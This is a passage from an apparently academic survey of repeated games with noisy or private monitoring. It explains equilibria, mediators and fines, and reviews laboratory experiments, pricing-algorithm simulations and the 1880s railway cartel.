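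In the second period, player 2 chooses between two actions according to whether the signal matched the coin. As long as player 1 has cooperated, this looks like a fair random choice and the players get 3 each. After a deviation, the signal always matches, so player 2 always chooses the action that hurts player 1, who then gets 1. Player 2 follows the plan, still believing that player 1 cooperated. By deviating, player 1 gains 1 in the first period but loses 2 in the second, so this two-period game has an equilibrium in which the players cooperate and get 10 each in the first period.

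The third example has three players and a signal that shows how many of them cooperated. If player 3 defects, the others learn that somebody did, but because the signal doesn't identify the defector, they disagree about who it probably was. These different suspicions lead them to choose actions that hurt player 3 more than any PPE could.

These constructions vary in how fragile they are. The second example still works after a small change in either the payoffs or the signal probabilities alone, but after almost any small change in both, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the players get 3 in each period.

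### When players' payoffs vary slightly

The two-state plan requires indifferent players to follow it exactly. Bhaskar argued in 2000 that this is a weakness, because real payoffs differ slightly from those in the model. Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, turned the objection into a general result.

Suppose that the cost of effort in the game above varies slightly from period to period and that only the player concerned knows today's cost. A player who was indifferent now strictly prefers to cooperate when the cost is low and to defect when it is high. The player's own state doesn't affect that player's payoff, so the player behaves the same way in both states. Nobody then carries out the punishments, and the plan fails. Barton proves that with small private shocks like these, belief-free equilibria produce only the outcomes of the one-period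 game.

Barton also proves that, when the public signal is noisy and the shocks are present, every equilibrium in which players do not randomise or act on their private shocks is a PPE. This justifies the restriction to public strategies on grounds other than convenience. However, equilibria close to the original ones may survive if players randomise in a way that makes their past actions informative about their future ones. Barton considers these equilibria hard to construct.

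Players can also use private information without being indifferent between actions. In *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2008), each player receives a private signal of what the others did and uses it to infer what they saw. In the resulting equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma, each player strictly prefers the prescribed action, so neither randomises. This equilibrium outperforms the belief-free equilibria because it transfers some future payoffs from one player to the other instead of destroying them.

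Barton points out a drawback of public strategies that is unrelated to false alarms. A player must behave the same way after the same signals whether or not they have shirked, so a player who shirked cannot make amends. In Barton's example, N people each contribute between 0 and 1 to a public good and see the exact total. Each unit contributed is worth κ to every person, with κ between 1/2 and 1, so contributing leaves the contributor worse off but benefits the group. Each person can subtract their own contribution from the total to work out how much the others fell short.

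In what Barton calls an atonement equilibrium, a person who shirked contributes in full in the next period while the others hold back a little, just enough to cancel what the shirker gained, and then cooperation resumes. With three people and κ = 0.7, this works if δ is at least 0.43. A public strategy with equally short and mild punishments requires everybody to hold back after a shortfall, including the person who caused it, and works only if δ is at least 0.64. Longer punishments would support contributions at lower δ in either case, so the advantage of atonement is that the group can recover faster.

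Atonement becomes difficult once the total is noisy. If nobody ever shirks in equilibrium, an innocent person who sees a low total concludes that it was bad luck and has no reason to expect anyone to atone. People act on a low total only if there is a real chance that somebody shirked, so the equilibrium must include some shirking. Barton argues informally that noisier signals require more shirking and more lenient punishments.

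The two-state plan also requires the players to know the signal probabilities exactly, since these probabilities determine ε. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, consider partners who know that effort makes good outcomes more likely but not by how much, and look for public strategies that remain an equilibrium whatever the true probabilities are. Patient players can get nearly what they would get if they knew the probabilities, provided the signals meet rank conditions like those of the folk theorem and reveal the true probabilities even when one player deviates. These equilibria do not rely on players being indifferent. In some partnerships, however, the players cannot tell the effects of shirking from those of low productivity, and their payoffs stay bounded away from efficiency.

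### Releasing the signals late

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) show that partners can avoid most of the loss in value without private strategies if they learn the signals later.

Suppose an accountant in the running example records the signals and reveals them every T periods. The partners must not learn their earnings earlier, since these would reveal the signals. They cooperate throughout each block of T periods and punish only if all T signals were bad. If nobody defects, punishment occurs with probability 0.1ᵀ. If one partner defects in one period, punishment is four times as likely.

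Let τ be the size of the punishment for each partner, measured in units of one period's payoff. For patient partners, a single defection gains 1 and raises the chance of punishment by 3 × 0.1ᵀ, so τ must be at least 1/(3 × 0.1ᵀ). The expected punishment per block is then

0.1ᵀ × τ = 1/3.

This equals the loss previously needed to sustain a single period of cooperation, but it now sustains T periods, so the loss falls to 1/(3T) per period. Defecting more than once is even less attractive, because defecting in k periods multiplies the chance of punishment by 4ᵏ, which grows much faster than the gain of k.

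If the partners punish only when every signal in a block is bad, the punishment must be enormous because it is almost never triggered. A more moderate test works at lower discount factors. If blocks last ten periods and the partners punish after at least four bad signals, the probability of punishment is 0.0128 when both cooperate. One defection raises that probability by 0.0134, so the expected loss is 0.955 per block, or about 0.096 per period. The table compares the plans.

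| When the partners may punish | Each partner's payoff when very patient | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|
| After each bad signal | 1.667 | 0.667 |
| After two bad signals in a block of two | 1.833 | 0.951 |
| After three bad signals in a block of three | 1.889 | 0.9945 |
| After four bad signals in a block of four | 1.917 | 0.9995 |
| After at least four bad signals in a block of ten | 1.904 | 0.98 |

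Delay helps only if the partners cannot see the signals along the way. Suppose they use blocks of two periods and see each signal at once. In nine blocks out of ten the first signal is good, so no punishment can follow whatever happens in the second period, and both would defect in that period. Adding a separate punishment for the second period cannot raise the partners' total above 10/3, because the proof of that limit covers every plan that uses immediate signals, however long it waits. Lengthening the period during which the partners cannot change their actions has a similar effect to delay, as the earlier results on frequent moves showed. With delayed signals, the partners can still change their actions but have learned nothing that would make them want to.

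*The Value of Linking*, a preliminary draft by Chan and Zhang (2015), describes delaying information as a way to reduce the number of deviations a plan must deter. A partner who sees the signals as they arrive can condition each period's effort on all earlier signals, and the plan must make every such deviation unprofitable. If the partner sees nothing until the end of the block, they can only choose how many periods to shirk in, and which ones.

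If each player gets a private reading, the players can create the delay themselves by keeping their readings secret until the end of each block, then announcing them and deciding on rewards and punishments. Olivier Compte showed in 1998 that this can work when players' readings are independent, and Obara, Zheng, and Chan and Zhang later covered correlated readings. Players must be willing to report honestly, which is easier to arrange if a player's report affects only the payoffs of others. They must also not learn too much from their own readings about whether punishment is coming. If two partners' readings usually agree, a partner who has had a run of good readings can guess that the other has too, concludes that the block will not end in punishment, and starts to shirk.

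*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test as the review. Players agree to randomise in certain proportions and see each other's actual choices, but not the proportions. They run a hypothesis test on the record and switch to permanent punishment if it rejects the hypothesis that everyone has kept to the agreement. One version tests continuously and keeps the probability of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen level, but deters only players who deviate in the same way in every period. Another version tests the record in batches of fixed length and deters any deviation, but does not limit the risk of a false punishment over the whole game.

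Both versions can come close to any feasible payoffs above the guaranteed minimum if the players are patient. They use a weaker notion of equilibrium, which lets players disregard histories that are very unlikely to occur. In the running example, a partner who watched the record could exploit such histories. Each action in this model can also be traced to the player who took it, so the test has to distinguish a deviation from chance but not one player from another. The same is true in the two practical examples that Capitaine and colleagues give, audits of companies' accounts and the long-term blood records that anti-doping agencies keep on athletes.

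### Secret instructions and proof of innocence

Delayed information leads to fewer false alarms, but each one still triggers punishment of both partners. A mediator can remove the need for collective punishment. David Rahman and Ichiro Obara showed in 2010 that this is possible without identifying who deviated. For each tempting deviation, the mediator only needs to be able to secretly arrange some pattern of play that would clear at least one member of suspicion. That member can then receive whatever the others pay.

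The running example shows how this works when the signal can only be good or bad. Before each period, a mediator privately tells each partner to work or to rest. Both are told to work with probability 0.9, only player 1 with probability 0.05, and only player 2 with probability 0.05. Neither knows the other's instruction. After the signal, the mediator announces both instructions. If both partners were told to work, nothing happens, regardless of the signal. If player 2 was told to rest, the partners settle as follows.

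- After a bad signal, player 1 pays player 2 57 units, where a unit is the gain from defecting once.
- After a good signal, player 2 pays player 1 38 units.

If player 1 was told to rest, the roles are reversed.

Player 2 cannot be suspected of shirking in these periods, because player 2 was told to rest. If player 1 works as told, the bad signal has probability 0.4, and player 1's expected payment is 0.4 × 57 − 0.6 × 38 = 0. If player 1 secretly rests too, the probability rises to 0.6 and the expected payment rises to 19. A player told to work believes that the other is resting with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The expected payment for shirking is therefore (0.05/0.95) × 19 = 1, which equals the gain from shirking. Player 2 has no reason to disobey either, because working would make the bad signal rarer and the payments less favourable to player 2.

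The payments lose no value, since one partner receives what the other pays. The only loss comes from one partner resting in a tenth of all periods, which lowers the average payoff from 2 to 1.9. The partners will make the payments if refusing ends their cooperation for good. The largest payment is 57, and future cooperation is worth 1.9 × δ/(1 − δ), so the plan works if δ is at least 0.968. If the mediator tells each partner to rest only once in a hundred periods, the largest payment rises to 297 and each partner gets 1.98, but δ must be at least 0.993.

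The partners could not do this without the mediator by randomising on their own. If player 2 decided in secret when to rest, then after every bad signal player 2 would claim to have been resting, and after every good one to have been working. Kandori and Obara's equilibrium avoids this problem by letting players act on their secret past actions without announcing them, but it works only if a player's own defection makes the signal more informative. In the running example resting makes the signal less informative, but the mediator's plan still works because it identifies one partner as innocent.

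Chan and Zhang use these ideas to determine which punishments a group can avoid. They call an event public if, whenever it occurs, every player is sure that it has occurred, that the others are sure, and so on. Players cannot avoid punishment that depends only on such events, but they can make the rest negligible by linking many periods, as in the plans with delayed signals. In a prisoner's dilemma without secret instructions, the signal itself is a public event, and Chan and Zhang's formula for the minimum punishment gives the same loss of 1/3 for each partner as in the running example.

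When instructions are secret, each partner knows only their own, so a bad signal is consistent with several combinations of instructions. According to Chan and Zhang, punishment that lowers the players' total payoff is then necessary only for a deviation that meets two conditions. First, it leaves the relative likelihood of these combinations unchanged after every public signal. Second, every other player could change the frequencies of the signals in exactly the same way. Shirking in the running example doesn't meet the first condition. It makes a bad signal four times as likely if the other partner was told to work but only 1.5 times as likely if the other was told to rest, so it changes the relative likelihood of the combinations after a bad signal. Partners who are patient enough, have a mediator and can pay each other can therefore get payoffs as close to 2 each as they like.

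Sannikov and Skrzypacz found that collusion is impossible when firms move often and see only a noisy price. Rahman replied in 2014 that the firms could still collude with the help of a mediator, by combining secret instructions about output with infrequent exchange of information. Chan and Zhang summarise the result as showing that patient players can come close to efficiency this way even if public information arrives continuously. The impossibility result still holds for firms that react only to the price. It is unclear whether a cartel could find a mediator it trusted to know every firm's instructions and keep them secret.

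Messages between the players can sometimes replace the mediator if each player has a separate reading. Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima proved in 1998 that, under suitable conditions, such players can sustain all payoffs covered by the folk theorem by announcing what they saw. Rewards to players whom the announcements clear offset the punishments, so the total punishment is zero. If two players' readings usually agree when both cooperate and diverge when one defects, a mismatch suggests a defection even if each reading alone is too noisy to be useful. The players can detect the mismatch only by talking to each other.

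Antitrust law prohibits firms that want to collude from communicating openly about their agreements. Kandori gives this as the reason theorists have concentrated on private monitoring without communication.

### Fines and compensation

Payments were part of the mediator's plan, but they can also help partners who have only a public signal. Because players can see whether somebody pays, a threat against a partner who refuses to pay works as threats do when all actions are visible, and in equilibrium nobody has to carry it out.

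The game with one good and two bad signals shows the benefit of payments. Player 1 pays player 2 five units after bad 1, and player 2 pays player 1 five units after bad 2. As with transfers of future payoffs, a defection costs the defector a fifth of the payment on average, which here equals the gain of 1. The partners get exactly 2 each. Future cooperation is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) to each of them, so they are willing to pay 5 if δ is at least 5/7, or 0.714. Without money, the limit at δ = 0.9 was 1.906, because unequal play in later periods lowered the total. With money, the suspected player pays at once and both then return to work.

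Payments are equally effective if only one side's effort is hidden. Economists call such arrangements relational contracts when no court can enforce the payments, and Levin published a widely used model of them in 2003. Suppose a worker's effort costs 1 and raises the probability of a good result from 0.6 to 0.9, and nobody can prove in court what the result was. A bonus of 10/3 after a good result is just enough to make the worker exert effort, since 0.3 × 10/3 = 1. But the employer must prefer paying the bonus to losing the worker. If the relationship is worth 2 per period in total and the employer receives all of it, the employer will pay when δ is at least 0.625. No value is lost when the result is bad by chance, because the employer keeps the bonus.

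Payments also make equilibria simpler. In a game with a public signal and payments, players can obtain every PPE payoff by choosing the same actions in every period, as long as everybody pays what they owe. The payments after each signal provide the incentives. If somebody refuses to pay, the players go through one harsh phase and then return to a better one. This makes the possible payoffs at every discount factor much easier to compute than they are by shrinking sets of promised future payoffs.

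In the running example, allowing payments does not reveal which partner should pay. Payments between the two add up to zero, so, like transfers of future payoffs, they cannot punish both at once after a bad signal. Deterring both requires each to pay a fine to somebody else, such as a charity. The fine must be at least 10/3 and is due in one period in ten, so it costs each partner at least 1/3 on average and leaves at most 5/3, as before. The proof that their total payoff cannot exceed 10/3 still holds if the continuation payoffs include the payments.

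An advantage of the fine over permanent defection is that the partners go on cooperating after paying it. This works when δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Regular payments also let the partners divide the total of 10/3 in almost any way. At δ = 0.9, each partner must keep at least 0.37 for the fine to be worth paying, so one of them could get as much as 2.96. Without money, an anonymous signal rules out such unequal divisions even for very patient partners, whose most unequal efficient division gave one of them 2.08 and the other 0.83. But both partners would still prefer to waive the fine after a bad signal, for the same reason that firms would prefer to skip a price war.

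## Experiments with people and with pricing algorithms

Theory leaves open which of the many equilibrium payoffs players will reach, and laboratory experiments can help to answer that question.

No experiment can last forever, so the computer ends the game after each round with a fixed probability. If the game continues with probability 0.9, a subject who cares about total earnings has the same incentives as a player with δ = 0.9. When a game ends, the subjects start a new one with someone else, which lets them gain experience. To compare experiments with different payoffs, economists rescale the results so that 0 means permanent mutual defection and 1 means permanent mutual cooperation.

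### When the signal points only to the pair

Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, had 240 students play a game close to the running example in the laboratory. Two cooperators got 25 points each and two defectors got 16. If only one player defected, the defector got 28 and the cooperator 15. After each round both players saw the same noisy number, which averaged 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had and 16 if neither had. The signal was anonymous, and subjects learned their earnings only when the game ended, so this number was their only information about the other player's choices. After each round the game continued with probability 0.9.

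Different groups of subjects faced different amounts of noise. One control group saw no signal, and another met a new partner in every round and saw what that partner had done.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Highest likelihood ratio | Best symmetric equilibrium | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | 7.4 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 5.7 | 1.65 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 14.1 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.47 |
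| No signal | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| New partner every round | – | 0 | 0.42 |

The loss formula reproduces the theoretical column. A defector gains 3 points, a third of the 9-point difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. At a standard deviation of 5.7, even the lowest readings are only 1.65 times as likely after one defection as after none, so the loss from false alarms is 0.333/0.65, or 0.51 of that difference. At 14.1 the loss would be 1.5 times the difference, more than cooperation is worth.

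Subjects earned less as the noise increased, as the theory predicts, but they earned less than the best equilibrium payoff when the signal was good and more when it was poor. Much of the excess probably has nothing to do with threats, since even subjects who met a new partner every round got 0.42. The groups diverged with experience. By the last game, 85 percent of subjects opened with cooperation in the three treatments where an equilibrium supports it, compared with 41 percent in the others.

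The theoretical column covers only equilibria in which both players act alike. At a standard deviation of 5.7, the partners could do better by taking turns to cooperate, as the two radio users did. Taking turns is an equilibrium at δ = 0.9 and gives 0.61 on average, which is the most that any PPE without randomised actions can give but less than the subjects' 0.70.

Aoyagi and Fréchette then estimated which rules the subjects followed. They considered rules with a cooperative state and a punishing state, in which the latest signal decides when to switch. In three of the four treatments with a signal, the simplest rule, which is to cooperate if the last signal was above a threshold and defect otherwise, fitted about as well as the most general one. A low signal therefore makes both partners likely to defect, so punishment is collective, but it usually ends as soon as a high signal appears.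 Grim trigger, which gives the best symmetric payoff in theory, does not describe the data.

Aoyagi and Fréchette also tested whether subjects act on their own past actions. A subject who has just defected knows that this lowered the average signal by 2, and could discount a low reading. Subjects did not do this, and at a standard deviation of 5.7 they did the opposite, requiring a higher signal to cooperate again after their own defections. Aoyagi and Fréchette conclude that subjects use the signal more as a cue for switching together than as evidence about the partner. This supports the usual focus on public strategies, although the subjects were not playing the best public equilibrium. When the standard deviation exceeds about 4.8, the single-threshold rule is not an equilibrium at any threshold.

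Embrey, Fréchette and Stacchetti ran a noisy partnership experiment in 2013 that also examined renegotiation. Their public signal had two values, as in the running example. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015) report that their subjects were more lenient (slower to punish) and more forgiving (readier to cooperate again after punishing) than people who can see each other's actions. A significant share followed a rule called Sum2. The player keeps a count that starts at 0, rises by one after a good signal (to at most 2) and falls by one after a bad signal (to at least −2), and cooperates as long as the count is not negative. After a run of good signals, the player keeps cooperating even after two bad ones in a row. Two players using Sum2 always have the same count, so they start and stop punishing together.

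Forgiveness is weak evidence that subjects think about renegotiation. We would expect it from partners who drop punishments that hurt them both, but a person who simply reacts to the latest signal will also look forgiving. Aoyagi and Fréchette's subjects forgave quickly too, and they had no opportunity to talk.

Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, tested the theory of frequent moves. Their subjects chose outputs in a duopoly, saw only a noisy price, and had to wait a shorter or longer time before changing their output. Reacting quickly helps firms collude when they can see what their rivals do, but this advantage disappeared with noisy prices. The result agrees in direction with Sannikov and Skrzypacz's theorem, though the theorem is stronger because it implies that collusion becomes impossible in the limit as moves become more frequent.

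### When each player has a separate signal

In theory, much more cooperation is possible when the signal shows who probably defected. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied this case with 384 subjects and a continuation probability of 7/8. Cooperating cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each chosen move with probability 1/8. Subjects saw both moves as carried out and learned when the computer had reversed their own, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was intended.

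With the smallest benefit, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated 32 percent of the time. With the three larger benefits, where cooperation can be part of an equilibrium, they cooperated 49 to 61 percent of the time. In these treatments, subjects kept cooperating in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds just after their partner's first defection, versus 13 to 42 percent in comparable games without errors. After cooperation had broken down, they returned to it in 18 to 33 percent of rounds, versus 6 to 28 percent without errors.

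The most common cooperative strategies were also lenient. Some subjects punished once or twice after two defections in a row, and others permanently stopped cooperating only after two or three in a row. Around 65 percent of subjects used strategies that look back more than one round, compared with 28 percent in games without errors.

This is still far from the theoretical maximum. With the largest benefit, the partners could cooperate until a round in which both moves come out as defections, and then defect forever. Such a round is seven times as likely when one partner defects as when neither does. This plan is an equilibrium and yields 90 percent of the gain from cooperation, but subjects in this treatment cooperated 59 percent of the time. Subjects cooperated about as often at an error rate of 1/16 (82 percent of the time) as with no errors (78 percent).

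Many subjects in every treatment seemed to always defect, even where cooperative strategies earned more. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber take this as a sign that subjects had not finished learning. No strategy accounted for more than 30 percent of subjects in any treatment, so the experiments did not single out one equilibrium, and the best reply depended on whom a subject met. The subjects also played a game of pure giving afterwards, and their generosity did little to explain who cooperated when the payoffs strongly favoured cooperation. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

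Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette changed only what 206 subjects could see in a repeated game with a continuation probability of 0.9. One group saw the partner's actions. A second saw a public signal about each player that was wrong 10 percent of the time. A third saw only the signal about the partner, so nobody knew what the partner had seen. In the last four games, subjects cooperated in 46 percent of all rounds when they saw actions, 58 percent with public signals and 46 percent with private ones. The difference between the action and public-signal groups is statistically significant, so adding noise to a public record increased cooperation.

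With these payoffs, the rate of cooperation equals the share of the available gain that subjects get, so the subjects with public signals got 0.58. They were more tolerant than partners who defect forever after the first bad signal about either of them, who would get only 0.37. Partners who reacted only to rounds in which both signals are bad would get 0.92, and this is also an equilibrium.

The table shows how often subjects cooperated, given what they had done and seen in the previous round.

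| Own last action and signal about the partner | Actions visible | Public signals | Private signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, good signal | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperated, bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Defected, good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Defected, bad signal | 11% | 14% | 11% |

After a good public signal about the partner, subjects who had cooperated did so again 92 percent of the time, while subjects who had defected cooperated only 47 percent of the time. A public strategy with a longer memory produces this gap, because a subject who defected last time was often in the middle of a punishment, so the gap is not enough to show that subjects used private strategies.

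A sharper test concerns a simple belief-free equilibrium, related to Kandori and Obara's two-state plan, in which a player's choice depends only on the last signal. A more accurate signal makes it easier to keep the other player indifferent, so players should react less strongly to it. The predicted gap between cooperation rates after good and bad signals is 0.29 when actions are visible and 0.37 with either kind of noisy signal. The measured gaps were 0.35 with visible actions, 0.25 with public signals and 0.30 with private ones, so people reacted more strongly when signals were accurate, the opposite of the prediction. Matsushima and Toyama, who varied the accuracy of private signals, also found that subjects reacted more to accurate ones.

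Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette estimated which mixture of 15 candidate strategies best explains the subjects' choices. When subjects could see each other's actions, the most common cooperative strategies were tit-for-tat (copy the partner's last move) and grim trigger. With public signals, grim trigger fell from 12 to 4 percent of subjects. About 20 percent always cooperated, 19 percent always defected, and 29 percent waited for two bad signals in a row before punishing once or twice. Lenient strategies rose from a third of the total to about half. In the published version (2019), they conclude that these changes in strategy reduce the effect of noise on efficiency.

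The method can find only the 15 strategies on its list. None of them has a player make amends by cooperating during a deserved punishment, which the partner then ends. Tit-for-tat comes close, since a player defects after a bad signal about the partner while the partner goes on cooperating. But that defection produces a bad signal about the punisher, and the partner retaliates. The experiment shows that subjects punish the player with the bad signal, but not whether they make the transfers on which the folk theorem relies.

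Whether players see the same signals also matters less than theory suggests. The experiments in *Private Monitoring Revisited* compared public with private signals at several levels of the benefit and cost of cooperating. Public signals led to more cooperation only when the cost was high and the benefit was low.

### Fining the person the record points to

Subjects in these games can punish only by withholding cooperation. Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, gave 339 subjects a separate way to punish. Groups of three played 50 rounds. In each round, members either kept 20 tokens or put all of them into a common account, which paid each member half a point per token. Each member earned 30 points if everybody contributed and 20 if nobody did.

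In half the groups, the public record wrongly showed "no contribution" for 10 percent of contributors, but it never showed a contribution for someone who had not made one. Some groups could then spend points to fine a particular member. The regular fine took 3 points from the target for each point spent and could not exceed what the target had earned in that round. The strong fine took 6 points for each point spent and had no such limit.

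| | Average contribution | Points spent on fines | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record, no fines | 5.59 | – | 22.80 |
| Accurate record, regular fines | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 |
| Accurate record, strong fines | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 |
| Noisy record, no fines | 4.04 | – | 22.02 |
| Noisy record, regular fines | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 |
| Noisy record, strong fines | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 |

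Subjects with a noisy record and regular fines ended up with less than the 20 points they would have had if nobody had ever contributed or punished. In a rank test, they did significantly worse than groups with strong fines, but not significantly worse than groups without fines (p = 0.32).

Noise could have reduced earnings by less than it did. A member who keeps the tokens gains 10 points and raises the chance of a bad record from 0.1 to 1, so an expected fine of 11.1 points after each bad record would be enough to deter this. Members who contributed would then lose 1.1 points per round on average, and the punishers another 0.4, leaving 28.5 of the possible 30. The subjects punished more often than this because many members had in fact not contributed. Punishment also had less effect on these members than it did when the record was accurate. Contributors who were fined anyway were less likely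 to contribute in the next round.

Fines in this experiment destroy points, whereas in the theory the other players can receive what the suspect loses. The number of rounds was also fixed, so selfish players should neither contribute nor pay to punish. The results are better evidence of how people respond to unjust punishment than of which repeated-game equilibrium they select.

### Larger groups

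Theory predicts that collective punishment fails in large groups when the signal is noisy. Most laboratory work on group size has used games without noise. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, compared groups of two, three, four, six and nine people. Players could change their choices at any moment, and games lasted 60 seconds on average. The payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, a lone defector and a lone cooperator were the same in every group, so the minimum discount factor δ needed for cooperation was also the same. Cooperation still fell as groups grew.

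Their explanation is strategic uncertainty. A cooperative equilibrium exists in every group, but cooperating is riskier when it depends on more people. A large group may therefore fail to cooperate even when everyone can see what the others do. This problem of selecting an equilibrium adds to the problem of information. Boczoń and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of uncertainty in groups of two, four and ten, in games where a single defector among the others denies a cooperator the benefit.

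The effect of group size is less clear in public goods games with a fixed number of rounds. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Diederich and colleagues with 1,110 subjects in which larger groups, of up to 100 people, contributed more. These experiments don't test the limits on collective punishment because they have no noisy public signal.

### Pricing algorithms

Simulations replace subjects with programs that set outputs or prices. Most use Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each choice in each situation. It usually makes the choice with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, and it updates the table with the result.

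Calvano and colleagues in 2021 had algorithms play a duopoly in which firms choose outputs and demand fluctuates at random, as in Green and Porter's model. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), the algorithms colluded much as they do in games with visible prices. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, summarise the result as showing that noise modestly weakens collusion. In the simulations of *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), two algorithms could collude if both saw the state of demand. If only one did, it lowered its price in booms, the other mistook this for cheating, and the resulting price wars lowered prices in every state.

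High profits do not prove that the programs deter each other. Calvano and colleagues argued in 2020 that programs do deter each other when firms' prices are visible. When they forced one program to undercut for a single period, its rival cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test on 1,024 pairs of trained programs and found the same pattern, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

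They then froze the programs and ran further tests.

- A forced price increase set off the same price war as a price cut.
- The best possible deviation, which takes the rival's reactions into account for as long as the game lasts, raised profit by 17.5 percent on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could gain by changing its behaviour.
- Three quarters of the programs undercut a new opponent that played grim trigger within four periods, and so lost a cooperative arrangement that was on offer.
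- When programs from different training runs met, 80 percent of the price increase above the competitive level disappeared.

Almost none of these pairs were in equilibrium in the repeated-game sense. Prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never tried the profitable deviations. On the other side, retaliation does deter a simple undercut, and a firm may never compute the best deviation. The profit from that deviation also fell to 10.4 percent in five pairs that trained longer under the original stopping rule.

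Sivachandran and Paleja start from the opposite assumption, motivated by earlier experiments, that the programs have learned a system of punishments. They penalised programs for reacting differently to a rival's cooperation and defection, and also steered them towards competitive play. Collusion fell substantially in price and output games. The penalty should have made little difference if retaliation played no role, but because they made both changes together, its effect cannot be separated from that of the steering.

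*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) proves a theorem about a different kind of program. Each program forms beliefs about its rivals' strategies, responds almost optimally, tests the beliefs against noisy signals and experiments less when its profits are high. In the output game, if firms are patient, remember enough signals and receive accurate ones, the programs spend nearly all their time in approximate PPE that pay every firm more than one-period competition. Here the punishments do deter, because the programs work out their best responses. The design of the programs also affects which equilibrium is selected. Rules that make all the programs equally prone to experiment favour the equilibrium with the highest profit for the worst-off firm, while a firm whose program needs higher profits before it experiments less can steer play towards equilibria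 that pay it more.

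## Records of real cartels

Economists have tested the price-war model most often on the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s. The cartel operated openly, so weekly figures for its rates and tonnages survive. Each railway could not see whether its rivals were giving shippers secret discounts, so when it lost traffic, it could not tell whether a rival had cheated or demand had changed. From time to time rates collapsed and then recovered.

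### The railway cartel

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, assumed that each week from 1880 to 1886 was either cooperative or part of a price war, and used a switching regression to infer which. One equation relates tonnage to the rate and to demand conditions, such as whether ships could use the Great Lakes. A second relates the rate to tonnage and costs, and adds a markup in cooperative weeks only. Porter estimated the markup and the share of cooperative weeks by finding the values that make the recorded figures most likely. If demand and costs alone explained the rates, the markup would be zero.

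Porter rejected that possibility. In cooperative weeks the rate was about 66 percent higher than in price wars and tonnage was about a third lower, so the railways' total revenue was about a tenth higher.

Contemporary reports also indicated when price wars were under way, but they were sometimes wrong. Sorting the weeks by these reports puts some war weeks among the cooperative ones and vice versa, which makes the two price levels look closer than they were. Lee and Porter (1984) developed a method that allows for such errors and again found that price fell significantly when cooperation broke down.

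These regressions show that rates moved between two levels, but the moves enter them as random events, so they cannot explain why rates moved. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, examined what set off the price wars, whether prices followed the demand cycle as Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts, and whether railways secretly cut prices. The last question matters because nobody cheats in Green and Porter's equilibrium. Ellison's estimates gave "some support" to Green and Porter's theory.

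Other explanations fit some of the same price cuts. Ships competed with the railways for grain once the ice on the Great Lakes melted, and the railways could predict the spring opening. As it approached, they had less future profit to lose by cheating, so the cartel may have had to lower its official rate to keep its members loyal. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the number of weeks left until the lakes opened, unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new railways all help to explain the downward revisions. An unexpected fall in demand could start a Green–Porter price war, but a predictable event gives the firms no new evidence about cheating. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, built expected demand cycles into the model. They used spot and futures prices for grain in Chicago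 and New York, and let the railways' markup vary with the cycle.

Debt may also explain why some cartels break down. A firm that may go bankrupt next year gives little weight to later profits, which amounts to having a low discount factor. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railways, which had borrowed heavily, with the express delivery companies of the same period, which were all creditors. The express cartel had no breakdowns. The comparison covers only two cartels, which differed in more than their debts, but it fits the theory's requirement that firms be patient.

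Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, doubts that price wars between the railways stabilised their cartel. The cartel's commissioner, Albert Fink, called it a "house of cards", and histories of the period describe real, secret cheating. Levenstein also notes that Green and Porter's model predicts much the same prices as a real collapse followed by a new agreement, so prices alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. In Porter's interpretation, the threat of price wars let the railways charge more than the competitive rate about three quarters of the time.

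The railways also may not have had to punish everyone. According to Levenstein's summary of Porter's argument, a price war started when a railway's market share fell below a trigger level. Market shares add up to 100 percent, so when one railway lost share, at least one other gained it, and any railway that gained was a suspect. The market price in Green and Porter's model doesn't help identify suspects in this way. The railways could in principle have used market shares to shift future traffic away from a suspect instead of lowering everyone's rates.

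### Bromine

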